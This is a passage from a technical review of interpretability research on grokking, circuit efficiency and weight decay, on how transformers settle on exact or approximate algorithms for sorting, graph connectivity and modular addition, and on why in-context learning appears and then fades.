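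Real networks don't always spread this far across frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' transformer relied on only five frequencies even after long training with strong weight decay. Schiffman's argument assumes that the penalty grows with the square of each amplitude, as it does when κ = 1, and that different frequencies use nearly separate parameters. If either assumption fails, spreading has less benefit.

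Weight decay can also simplify individual neurons while the network as a whole becomes more redundant. In the two-layer networks that He and colleagues studied, weight decay pruned each neuron towards a single frequency, although the neurons together covered all the frequencies.

Spreading a computation out makes it harder to destroy. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares concentrated and distributed circuits for addition modulo 31. The distributed circuit scored 0.77 for tolerance to random deletions, against 0.67 for the concentrated one. When deletions were based on weight size instead, the distributed circuit scored 0.58 and the concentrated one 0.33.

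Schiffman also argues that redundancy speeds up the takeover, because weight decay strengthens all the equivalent frequencies at once. His theory predicts a delay roughly proportional to 1/(weight decay × p) when p is large, and his experiments fit it closely. Networks with p of 17 or less did not grok within 50,000 steps. But a larger p means more pairs to memorise as well as more possible frequencies. Either could explain the results, because the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

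### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the takeover in individual neurons. They trained a network on *sparse parity*, where the input is a list of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and had to learn which three numbers mattered from 1,000 training examples.

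At each stage of training, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights until the network's predictions changed. Before grokking, this left a large, dense subnetwork. After grokking, six neurons were enough in three runs and eight in the other two. Known constructions compute the parity of three numbers with exactly six or eight neurons, so the small subnetwork may be one of these exact circuits, although the match in size is the only evidence.

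The few neurons that took over had been inactive during memorisation. Their weights began to grow rapidly shortly before test accuracy rose, while the weights of most other neurons shrank. This fits the efficiency account, in which the exact circuit grows while the total parameter norm falls. The experiments can't establish whether efficiency was the cause, because they used weight decay throughout.

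In a separate experiment on modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that a transformer's test accuracy before grokking matched the share of questions it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. For example, if it had memorised 3 + 8, it could also answer 8 + 3. On division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, accuracy before grokking was near zero. For addition, the exact circuit therefore replaces an earlier, approximate method that already generalises a little.

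### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection to the efficiency account is that networks can grok without any penalty on their parameters. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay still grokked, and that its parameter norm rose. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a similar result by Golechha for handwritten digits.

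In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the network moved to a solution with larger parameters even though one with smaller parameters already fitted the training examples well. Growing confidence does not explain away this rise in norm. They used squared error, which sets fixed target values for the outputs, so raising the logits past those targets does not lower the loss.

Their explanation is about features. In *lazy* training, the parameters w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output is approximately

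f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

A network can fit its training examples by reweighting the features it had at the start, or it can change the features themselves, which is called *rich* training. Grokking occurs when the initial features can fit the training examples but generalise poorly, and better features develop later.

The researchers also studied a quadratic function of D input numbers. Learning it with the initial features takes on the order of D² examples, but a network that learns new features needs only on the order of D. With a training set between these two sizes, a network can generalise only by learning features, and if it does so late, it groks. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant makes training lazier, which lengthened the delay before generalisation, while a small constant removed the delay. Reducing the constant also made grokking gradually disappear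 in the transformer from Nanda and colleagues' study.

That last result is consistent with Varma and colleagues' account, which also requires the exact circuit to be slower to learn. But grokking without weight decay shows that their account is incomplete, as they acknowledge. They suspect that gradient descent mildly favors efficient circuits on its own, and that weight decay adds to this effect. This would explain why grokking is usually slower without weight decay, but it fits poorly with the rising norm in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

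*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) calls the role of weight decay "somewhat debated" and suggests that regression tasks, where the network predicts a number, can't show grokking without it. Kumar and colleagues' work on a quadratic function is a counterexample, since the network grokked without any regularisation.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) gives a case simple enough to solve. Each input contains one weak feature that always determines the label and hundreds of strong features that are pure noise. The model quickly uses the noise to fit its training examples and only gradually learns to use the weak feature, so it can grok without weight decay.

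Weight decay can even prevent grokking in this model. The useful feature is weak, so the model needs large parameters to use it, and a strong enough penalty on those parameters outweighs the benefit of the exact solution. An exact circuit is therefore not always the more efficient one. In one set of experiments, weight decay of 0.001 stopped the model from reaching 95% test accuracy, while smaller values did not.

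Other evidence supports a role for weight decay in modular addition. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares ordinary gradient-based training with several alternative learning rules. Networks trained with some of these rules fitted the training examples but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. They retained weight that weight decay would normally remove, in directions that don't affect their answers on the training examples. Across nine configurations, the amount of this leftover weight separated the successful runs from the unsuccessful ones without overlap.

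### What sets the length of the delay

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), the delay in grokking depends on how fast a network learns the rule relative to how fast it memorises the answers. Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular division and measured how long they took to reach 99% test accuracy. They also measured how long networks of the same size took to memorise an equivalent set of random answers.

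Small networks generalised without a delay, even when they could have memorised the whole training set, because they were slow to memorise. The fitted formula gives a memorising time of about 37 epochs when the data would fill a tenth of a network's capacity and about 3,100 when it would fill half. Larger networks memorise faster, and consistent grokking began near, but not exactly at, the size at which memorising became faster than generalising.

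The same formulas predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would grok consistently. At moduli of 197 and 199, none of the network sizes that Song and Ye tried showed a delay in all ten runs. This is good evidence that relative speed determines whether there is a delay. It doesn't explain why a network that has already memorised its examples would later switch circuits, and the generalisation times may include some memorisation.

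Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the length of the delay from the rate at which weight decay shrinks the parameters. Their law is

delay ∝ log(V_mem/V_post) / (learning rate × weight decay),

where V_mem is the squared parameter norm when the network has memorised its examples and V_post is the squared norm after grokking. The logarithm appears because weight decay removes a fixed fraction of the parameters at each step. In 293 runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both the learning rate and the weight decay. A predictor based on the law had an average error of 34.6%.

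Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a weaker dependence on weight decay in a sweep of 384 configurations of a different kind of network. Doubling weight decay cut the time to grokking, counted from the start of training, by a factor of about 1.6. Truong and colleagues' law would predict a factor of 2 for the delay, which is a slightly different quantity. Doubling the share of pairs used for training cut the time to grokking by a factor of about 4. The norm fell in all 14 runs that Kataria tracked through a substantial delay, to a median of 42% of its value at memorisation.

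Truong and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a delay requires the memorised solution to have the larger norm. In 15 runs on sparse parity, the norm rose and there was no delay, which seemed to confirm this. But Merrill and colleagues saw grokking on sparse parity, so the result depends on the training setup as well as the task. The proof assumes regularised training, so it doesn't cover Kumar and colleagues' networks, which grokked without weight decay while their norm rose.

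### Escape by random noise

A delay can also arise without memorised answers. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied small linear networks that had to learn two features. They started some networks in a state that used only one feature. Small changes from this state raised the loss, so training was stuck until the noise from using a random batch of examples in each update pushed the network over this barrier.

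Networks with random starting values learned both features in about ten epochs, while the trapped networks took about 5,500. In a version with only 25 training examples, test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. These networks were too simple to memorise their noisy examples, so a late drop in test error doesn't prove that a network had previously relied on memorised answers.

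If noise causes the escape, the logarithm of the waiting time should be proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. The measurements fitted this closely (R² = 0.991), but Ersoy and Wiesner varied only the learning rate, so the effect of batch size is still a prediction. They had also deliberately created the trap that caused the delay. Their explanation can't apply to the main modular addition experiments of Nanda and colleagues or Varma and colleagues, because each update used the entire training set and so had no batch noise.

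### When generalisation disappears again

An exact circuit may not determine a network's output indefinitely, even if the training data never change. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network on 1,000 handwritten digits without weight decay for ten million steps. Test accuracy peaked around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this *anti-grokking* and also saw it in a transformer trained on modular addition.

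Anti-grokking looks like ungrokking, but it happens without the removal of any training examples. The efficiency account relies on weight decay, so it can't explain the collapse on digits, which happened without weight decay. When Prakash and Martin added weight decay, the digit network's accuracy fell only slightly. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a similar late collapse and also finds that the collapse depends on weight decay.

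Around the time of the collapse, the weight matrices developed abnormally large components that remained when Prakash and Martin shuffled the matrix entries. The digit network's first layer averaged 7.5 of these components without weight decay and two with it. Patterns shaped like particular digits also appeared in this layer, which suggests that the network had begun to rely on individual training examples. These findings do not establish that the large components caused the collapse.

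### Telling the explanations apart

Similar learning curves can have different causes, so the useful evidence comes from experiments in which the explanations make different predictions.

| Observation | Explanation it supports | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Removing training examples after grokking brings memorisation back | Circuit efficiency | Learning speed alone |
| A network groks without weight decay while its norm rises | Late feature learning | Efficiency or a falling norm as a general cause |
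| Small networks generalise at once although they could memorise | Competing timescales | Capacity to memorise as the cause of the delay |
| Grokking occurs when every update uses all the examples | Any explanation without batch noise | Noise-driven escape as a general cause |
| Test accuracy collapses on unchanged data | None of these explanations | The exact circuit as a permanent end state |

Late feature learning and competing timescales can explain why an exact circuit arrives late, but they don't explain ungrokking, in which a network abandons an exact circuit it already has. Efficiency does explain it, and also correctly predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect how much accuracy the network lost. For modular addition with weight decay, efficiency best explains which circuit ends up in control. The other accounts explain more about when the takeover happens.

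More than one of these explanations could be right. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that, according to surveys of the field, several mechanisms are likely to coexist across different losses, architectures and training methods. One way to separate them further would be to train a network without weight decay until it groks, then remove most of its training examples and continue training. If the exact circuit remained, that would suggest that weight decay causes ungrokking. If memorisation returned anyway, something else in training must favour it on small datasets.

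## Why training settles on an exact or an approximate algorithm

Circuit efficiency helps explain how an exact circuit replaces memorised answers. But training can also end in an approximate algorithm when every batch of examples is new and there is nothing to memorise. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort numbers under these conditions. The networks all reached perfect accuracy on inputs of the training length, but they used two different methods, only one of which kept working on longer inputs.

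### Two ways to sort

The network receives K different whole numbers between 1 and N in random order, followed by a separator, and must output them from smallest to largest. After it outputs a number, say 40, it has to find the next larger number in the input. If that number is 47, the *gap* is 7. In most experiments K was 16. Each layer had one attention head. The network received no information about token positions because that information would have tied it to the input length used in training.

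One attention layer is enough to sort. Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second layer's attention to see whether the trained networks also used it. Some networks still sorted every sequence, while the others sorted almost none. Removing the first layer's attention broke every network.

*Single-stage* networks search only in the first attention layer. After the network outputs 40, the head attends most strongly to the next larger number but also to others slightly above it. On average, about 3.6 numbers receive a weight above 0.04, so the head passes on a blend of several candidates. These networks could answer correctly even when the largest weight fell on a wrong candidate, so the researchers suspect that the MLPs select the answer from the blend.

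*Two-stage* networks search for the right number in both layers. At typical gaps, the first layer attends most strongly to it about 86% of the time and the second about 99.5% of the time. The first search seems to set an upper limit for the second. In one experiment, the current number was 250 and the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a larger number that they chose. The second layer's attention then usually peaked between 250 and that number. The peak moved up as they chose larger numbers, until it levelled off near 300. The second layer may therefore only have to rank the numbers in a short window instead of the whole vocabulary. The pattern did not hold when the chosen number was very close to 250, so the window doesn't explain how these networks handle small gaps.

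### Why longer inputs expose the difference

Two-stage networks can sort shuffled runs of consecutive integers, such as the numbers from 50 to 65, but single-stage networks fail. A likely reason is that, to find the number after 50, the single-stage head blends 51 with 52, 53 and 54, and the later layers then have to separate numbers that the network represents in similar ways.

Longer inputs are more crowded because they draw more numbers from the same range. The mean gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the probability that a given gap equals 1 is K/N. For N = 256, the same kind of counting gives these figures:

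| Numbers in the input | Mean gap | Chance that a gap is 1 | Chance that three successive gaps are all 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the failure to small gaps, which they describe as rare in training. The table suggests putting more emphasis on several gaps of 1 in a row, which training almost never includes. A sequence of 16 numbers contains about one gap of 1 on average, so a network that couldn't handle a single one would not have had perfect accuracy.

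Single-stage networks trained on 32 numbers got 89% of the steps right on a fully consecutive sequence, a kind of input whose expected frequency in training was about 10⁻³⁹. If the errors were independent, only about 3% of such sequences would come out completely sorted. Single-stage networks trained on 64 numbers, where runs are more common, got every step right.

The single-stage method is therefore an approximate algorithm, although its errors are too rare to show up in tests at the training length. The two-stage method isn't strictly exact either. When Gatmiry and colleagues left one wide gap between two neighbouring numbers, every network worked up to some gap size and then failed abruptly. Two-stage networks usually tolerated larger gaps, but the limit shrank for both kinds as the training length grew, because longer training sequences contain fewer large gaps. Two-stage networks trained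 on sequences of fewer than 16 numbers also varied in accuracy on longer inputs, and none was perfect.

A network can also generalise without a second stage. In one experiment, every network with two attention heads per layer instead of one was single-stage and sorted long inputs correctly.

### Two routes inside a two-stage network

The two methods are alternative circuits, since they form in different training runs. But a two-stage network contains two routes to the output, one through the second attention layer and one that bypasses it. After the researchers removed the second attention layer, most two-stage networks still gave the right next number at a gap of 1, but not at large gaps.

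Gatmiry and colleagues tested what each route controls by forcing attention onto a wrong number and recording how often the network output that number. In one version, they changed only the first layer's direct route and left the input to the second attention layer unchanged. In the other, they redirected the second attention layer. They ran both versions on 23 two-stage networks trained on sequences of 32 numbers up to 512.

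At a gap of 1, success varied widely between networks. On about 20% of the inputs, either intervention alone changed the answer. By a gap of 20, the direct route had almost no influence, while redirecting the second attention layer changed the answer nearly every time.

At small gaps, then, the two routes are at least partly redundant in some networks. The removal test is better evidence than forcing attention that the direct route computes the right answer, because forcing attention only shows that a route can carry a wrong answer. The redundancy also depends on the size of the current number. In another test without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 was near chance when the current number was small and almost perfect when it was above about 250.

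### Starting weights, vocabulary and width

The networks saw the same training data in the same order, so their random starting weights must have determined which method they learned. Gatmiry and colleagues found that they could control this by changing the scale of those weights. They trained 100 networks per condition, on 16 numbers up to 128.

| Scale of layer 1 | Scale of layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
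|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

The proposed explanation is that larger starting weights produce larger gradients, so the layer that starts with larger weights develops first. If the first layer solves the task early, the remaining loss does little to change the second. This fits the finding that in single-stage networks, the second attention layer almost never attends to the number that the network outputs. However, some networks whose second layer started with much larger weights relied on that layer too heavily and did worse on long inputs.

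The initial weight scale shared by both layers also matters. When both layers started with very small weights, about half the networks became two-stage, and with very large weights almost none did. At intermediate scales, the proportion changed unpredictably from one scale to the next.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports a similar dependence on starting weights when networks learn to add numbers written with their digits reversed. The networks practised addition on numbers of up to 16 digits and related tasks, such as working out only the carries, on numbers of up to 32 digits. Their ability to add numbers of 17 to 32 digits then varied considerably among five runs that differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy at these lengths also fluctuated during training, so when training stops may matter too. The experiment doesn't identify the circuits behind the difference.

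Networks trained to sort used the two-stage method more often when the vocabulary was larger. Nearly all were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. Wider networks were more often single-stage. With numbers up to 256, every network with 32-dimensional vectors was two-stage and none with 80-dimensional vectors was, and the two methods were equally common somewhere between 60 and 62 dimensions. A larger vocabulary makes neighbouring numbers harder to tell apart, while a wider vector leaves more room to separate them, so networks seem to use the second layer when sorting with one attention layer would be difficult.

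A network with spare layers may use more of them than it needs. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 four-layer networks with equal starting scales, each relied on at least two of its attention layers. Halving the starting scale of the last three layers produced 14 networks that relied on only the first. Those 14 failed on longer inputs, while the networks that used more layers succeeded.

### Minimum-finding reverses the result

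Whether a method with more stages generalises better depends on the task. It did in sorting, but when Gatmiry and colleagues ran the same comparison on finding the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks did better on longer inputs.

The networks were trained on lists of 16 numbers up to 4,096, this time with repeats allowed. Both kinds of network were accurate at that length but failed on different inputs. Two-stage networks had trouble when many values lay close to the minimum, and single-stage networks had more trouble with duplicates.

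Duplicates are hard for a single attention step because their weights add up. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of a₁ before the softmax, and n copies of the next smallest number each have a score of a₂. The minimum receives more weight than all the copies together only if

a₁ − a₂ > log n.

With one rival, a₁ only has to be larger than a₂, but with 20 copies it has to be larger by about 3. The researchers hypothesize that a second layer may help produce leads this large.

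Two-stage networks fail on values close to the minimum, and longer lists contain more of these. In sorting, however, longer inputs contain more runs of neighbouring numbers, which two-stage networks handle well. How well a method generalises therefore depends on whether longer inputs contain more of the cases it handles badly, which can't be determined from its number of stages. In a third task, paying an amount by repeatedly choosing the largest coin that fits, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better, but the correlation was weaker than in sorting and the networks did not fall into two clear groups.

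### Graph connectivity and powers of a matrix

On graph problems, the training data can determine whether an exact or an approximate circuit dominates. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of nodes in a random graph were joined by a path. Each graph had 20 nodes, and each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present.

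The networks got every pair right on almost all new random graphs, but almost never on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes. They also failed on graphs made of two separate cliques, groups in which every node is joined to every other. Adding layers and searching for better training settings did not help.

An exact algorithm for this task multiplies matrices. The *adjacency matrix* A has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and 0 elsewhere. Ye and colleagues also put 1s on the diagonal, which lets a walk stay at a node for a step. The entry of Aᵏ for nodes i and j counts the k-step walks from i to j, so it is positive exactly when the shortest path between them has at most k steps.

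An attention layer can compute such powers quickly because it multiplies three versions of its input, the queries, keys and values. If all three contain Aᵐ, the product contains

Aᵐ · Aᵐ · Aᵐ = A³ᵐ.

Starting from A, one layer can detect paths of up to 3 steps, two layers up to 9, and L layers up to 3ᴸ.

Ye and colleagues proved this for a simplified transformer that has no MLPs and appends each layer's output to the state instead of adding it. A graph's *diameter* is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between its connected nodes. With suitable weights, the network is right on every graph with a diameter of at most 3ᴸ. If its weights are non-negative and the graphs have enough nodes, it can't also be right on every graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1.

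The proof of this limit has two cases. In the first, some layer gives a positive score to a pair of unconnected nodes in some graph. Only a limited number of nodes contribute to that score, so the error remains when they are copied into a new graph with a separate chain of 3ᴸ + 1 steps. In the second case, no layer makes this mistake. The distance information can travel then at most triples with each layer, so the two ends of the chain get a score of zero.

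Trained networks came close to the predicted limits. Simplified networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart with two layers and up to 27 steps apart with three, but were unreliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9. The ends of a ten-node chain are only nine steps apart, so the networks that failed on two chains had enough layers to solve them.

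### The node-degree shortcut

Renaming the nodes of a graph doesn't change which ones are connected. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer of the simplified network respects this symmetry and has non-negative weights, the weights split into two parts. One part combines information only along the graph's edges and computes powers of A. The other adds up information from all the nodes and broadcasts the total, regardless of the edges.

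The broadcasting part amounts to an approximate algorithm based on *degree*, the number of edges at a node (here the 1s on the diagonal add one to each node's degree). In its simplest form, it scores a pair of nodes by multiplying their degrees. This often works on random graphs, where nodes with many edges tend to belong to the same large component.

It fails, for example, on a small graph where a, b and c form a triangle and d, e, f and g form a separate chain in that order. Nodes a, b, c, e and f have degree 3, while d and g have degree 2.

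| Pair | Connected? | Product of degrees | Entry of A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| d and g | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| a and d | No | 6 | 0 |
| a and e | No | 9 | 0 |

No threshold on the degree product classifies these pairs correctly, because any threshold low enough to accept d and g also accepts a and e. A³ gets all four right, and a one-layer network can compute it.

### Why over-large graphs strengthen the shortcut

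Increasing the weight of the degree shortcut raises the scores of many pairs, connected or not. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, raising the score of an unconnected pair by a small amount increases the loss by an amount proportional to 1. The same rise for a connected pair reduces the loss in proportion to

(1 − P)/P,

where P is the probability the network already gives to the pair being connected. When P is 0.1 this benefit is 9, so one such pair outweighs eight unconnected ones. At 0.5 the benefit is 1, and at 0.99 it is about 0.01.

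Early in training, P is low for most connected pairs, so both the matrix-power circuit and the shortcut grow. Once the matrix-power circuit handles the connected pairs within its range, P approaches 1 for those pairs and they stop strengthening the shortcut. The unconnected pairs continue to weaken the shortcut, so it shrinks.

This balance changes for a pair more than 3ᴸ steps apart, because the matrix-power circuit adds nothing to the pair's score. Only the shortcut can raise P, so the benefit of strengthening it stays large. The extreme case is a connected graph with a diameter above the limit. It has no unconnected pairs to count against the shortcut, so training on it can only strengthen the shortcut.

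The theorem about removing the shortcut is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It proves that the shortcut's weight must end at zero if the harm from unconnected pairs outweighs the benefit from connected ones. It does not prove that limiting the diameter of the training graphs guarantees this condition, so the argument for limiting the diameter depends on experiments.

Ye and colleagues first trained one-layer simplified networks on random graphs with eight nodes. Without any restriction, the weights became a mixture of the matrix-power circuit and the shortcut. The shortcut grew for about 200 of the 10,000 steps and then declined. These networks contained both an exact circuit (within its range) and an approximate one, while the sorting networks learned one method or the other. When two unconnected nodes have high degrees, the shortcut can interfere by raising a score that the matrix-power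 circuit leaves at zero.

When training excluded all graphs with a diameter above 3, the matrix-power part grew to nearly 100% of the weights, measured by their squared size. Limiting the diameter also helped ordinary two-layer transformers. After training only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, they succeeded on the two ten-node chains, where transformers trained without that limit had failed, and they improved on two cliques.

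Training graphs can be too easy. One-layer networks trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 2 solved test chains of size 2 but not of size 3, although one layer can reach three steps. Training therefore needs graphs at the network's limit as well as below it. A few graphs beyond that limit did little harm, and networks kept perfect scores on the chain test as long as the matrix-power part made up more than roughly 90% of the weights.

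### Which frequencies survive

In modular addition, training also selects which frequencies the network will use. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied this selection for the modulus p = 59, which allows 29 frequencies. The network turned each input number into a vector of 128 values, concatenated the two vectors, and passed them to an MLP with two hidden layers. The random starting vectors contained some of every frequency, but by the end of training usually only three to five remained.

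The researchers defined a frequency's *signal* as the squared size of its component in the number vectors. They took ten sets of starting vectors and trained 50 networks from each, changing only the MLP's starting weights and the selection of training examples. A frequency's initial signal correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived.

They then changed the signal directly. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest at the start, it survived almost every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. In another experiment, they left two frequencies at substantial strength and reduced the others almost to zero. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker survived more often the closer its strength was to the stronger one's. Sometimes a frequency that had started near zero also came back.

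How fast a signal changes in the first few steps also helps to predict survival. Weight decay shrinks all the signals at first, and those that shrink least are more likely to last. A linear classifier that used both initial signal and early change separated surviving from vanished frequencies with 83.8% accuracy. That accuracy is impressive only if Ding and colleagues balanced the two groups, because if four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will is already 86% accurate. The experiments that changed the signal are much better evidence.

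He and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a small initial advantage can be decisive. They analysed the frequencies inside a single neuron when the starting weights are small and the neuron squares its input. Let α and β be the sizes of one frequency's component in the neuron's input and output weights, and let D be the mismatch between their angles, which is zero when the output angle is twice the input angle. Early in training,

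dα/dt ≈ 2p·αβ·cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p·α²·cos D.

Larger components grow faster, and so do better-aligned ones. Growth also reduces the mismatch, which speeds up growth further.

For two perfectly aligned frequencies with α = √2·β, the equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one starts at β = 1 and the other at 1.2, in arbitrary units, the smaller has reached only 4 when the larger reaches 12, so a 20% lead has become a factor of 3. When the larger reaches 120, the smaller is at about 5.7.

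Neither frequency appears in the other's equation, so at this stage each grows independently of the other. Ding and colleagues prefer an ecological analogy, in which frequencies compete for limited resources and sometimes help one another. They modeled each signal's rate of change as a weighted sum of all the signals. The fitted model reproduced the first 1,000 steps well, with positive weights between some pairs and negative weights between others. But a flexible linear formula can fit many smooth curves, so the fit is weak evidence that the frequencies affect one another.

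How many frequencies survive depends on the network's capacity and on weight decay. When Ding and colleagues increased the length of the number vectors from 16 to 128, more frequencies survived. Stronger weight decay left fewer, while without weight decay all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise. Schiffman found the opposite trend in transformers that had already grokked, where continued weight decay spread the computation over more frequencies. The two experiments differed in both architecture and stage of training, so it is unclear which difference reversed the effect of weight decay.

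The learning rule can change how widely a network spreads the computation without changing the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained on modulo 31 with the standard rule used the equivalent of about 154 of their 256 neurons, measured by outgoing weights. Rescaling every neuron's gradient to the same size before each update raised that figure to 254. The networks used the same Fourier method under both rules, but average test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

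As in Zhong and colleagues' networks, one frequency was not enough, and Ding and colleagues had to keep three to bring the loss close to zero. But two frequencies can be enough if they are the right ones. They took the two that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, removed all the others from the same starting vectors, and trained again. The network reached a very low loss with just those two, faster than in the original run. When they kept two random frequencies instead, training was harder and the network ended up with at least three.

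## Rival circuits that share parts: in-context learning and copying

Two rival circuits in a transformer can use the same attention head, so learning one also builds part of the other, even if they later push the output towards different answers. In the efficiency account, by contrast, rival circuits are separate sets of parameters, so training can strengthen one without helping to build the other.

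### In-context learning can appear and then fade

*In-context learning* is the ability to do a new task from information in the prompt, without changing the network's parameters. Suppose a prompt gives one unfamiliar symbol the label 0 and another the label 1, then shows the first symbol again. A network can answer 0 by finding the earlier symbol and copying its label. With *in-weights learning*, the network answers from associations between symbols and labels stored in its parameters during training.

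The usual circuit for in-context learning is an induction head. Here the previous-token head in the first layer marks each label with the symbol before it. The second layer can then find the label that followed the current symbol earlier in the context and copy it.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) designed a task that both methods can solve. Each prompt contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it instead. To test for in-context learning alone, they relabelled two characters as 0 and 1 at random in each prompt, which made the memorised labels useless.

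Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak. Networks of every depth tested showed the same rise and fall, but the decline was slower when there were more characters to memorise.

This is grokking in reverse, since memorised answers replace a general method. Weight decay seemed to prevent the decline on the timescales tested, which suggests that the in-context circuit is more efficient. Without weight decay, that efficiency gives it no advantage, and a small difference in training loss could determine which circuit remains. Singh and colleagues suspect that in-context learning has a slightly higher loss because attention matches the final image to the earlier ones imperfectly.

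### A winning strategy that uses half of the losing one

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the decline in a network small enough to analyse in detail. The network had two attention layers and no MLPs, and its prompts contained only two labelled images before the final image.

The winning strategy was a hybrid that Singh and colleagues call *context-constrained in-weights learning*. The network picks the label in the prompt that belonged to the final image during training, regardless of which image it accompanies in the prompt. This is not pure in-weights learning, because the network performed barely above chance when the right label was missing from the prompt.

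Swapping the two labels in the prompt shows which strategy the network is using. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y had label 25, but a prompt labels X as 25 and Y as 24. If the final image is X, in-context learning gives 25 and the hybrid gives 24. On swapped prompts like this, the network first gave the in-context answer and ended up giving the hybrid's answer. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted towards the hybrid. If the task is to follow the labels in the prompt, the hybrid is an approximate algorithm that happens to be right on all the training data.

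Both strategies use the second layer to find a label and copy it to the output. They differ in the first layer, where heads attend to the previous token for in-context learning and to their own position for the hybrid. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by exchanging layers between checkpoints of the same run. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the network still went through the same change of strategy. Putting an earlier first layer into later checkpoints stopped the change at the point that layer came from.

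The researchers then tested whether the shared layer helps in-context learning form. They trained a network on labels that changed with every prompt, so only in-context learning could work. The network learned very slowly from random weights, but quickly when its second layer was taken from a hybrid network that had finished training and was held fixed.

That finished network had itself gone through a period of in-context learning, which could have left its second layer well suited to it. To rule this out, they took second layers from a network trained on data that only the hybrid could solve. Layers taken after between 9.8 million and 31.5 million training sequences still allowed in-context learning to form, while earlier and later ones did not. The hybrid's second layer therefore does help in-context learning form, but only for part of training, probably because the layer eventually becomes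 too specialised. When the hybrid was already complete before training switched to data that allowed both strategies, in-context learning never appeared.

### A minimal model and a way to make in-context learning last

Singh and colleagues reduced this to a small model with four vectors. Vectors b and c represent the shared parts, a is the part that only in-context learning uses, and d is the part that only the hybrid uses. Training minimises

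(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + ρ‖a⊗d‖².

The starred vectors are the correct values. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a circuit works only when all three of its parts are in place. The first factor measures the error of in-context learning, and the second measures the hybrid's error. The model multiplies these errors, so learning either mechanism well makes the loss small. The constant μ leaves some loss even when in-context learning is perfect, and the last term penalises having both a and d. In the simulation, d had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20, which made the hybrid slower to learn.

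The behaviour is easier to follow if we replace each vector with a single number. Suppose all the correct values are 1, the shared parts are already in place, and ρ is 0.1.

| a (in-context part) | d (hybrid part) | Loss if μ = 0.1 | Loss if μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In-context learning forms first because a is quicker to learn. If μ is 0.1, this brings the loss down to 0.1, and increasing d a little reduces it further. The penalty for having both parts then pushes a back towards zero, and the hybrid replaces in-context learning. If μ is zero, in-context learning has already removed all the loss, so nothing makes d grow and in-context learning stays.

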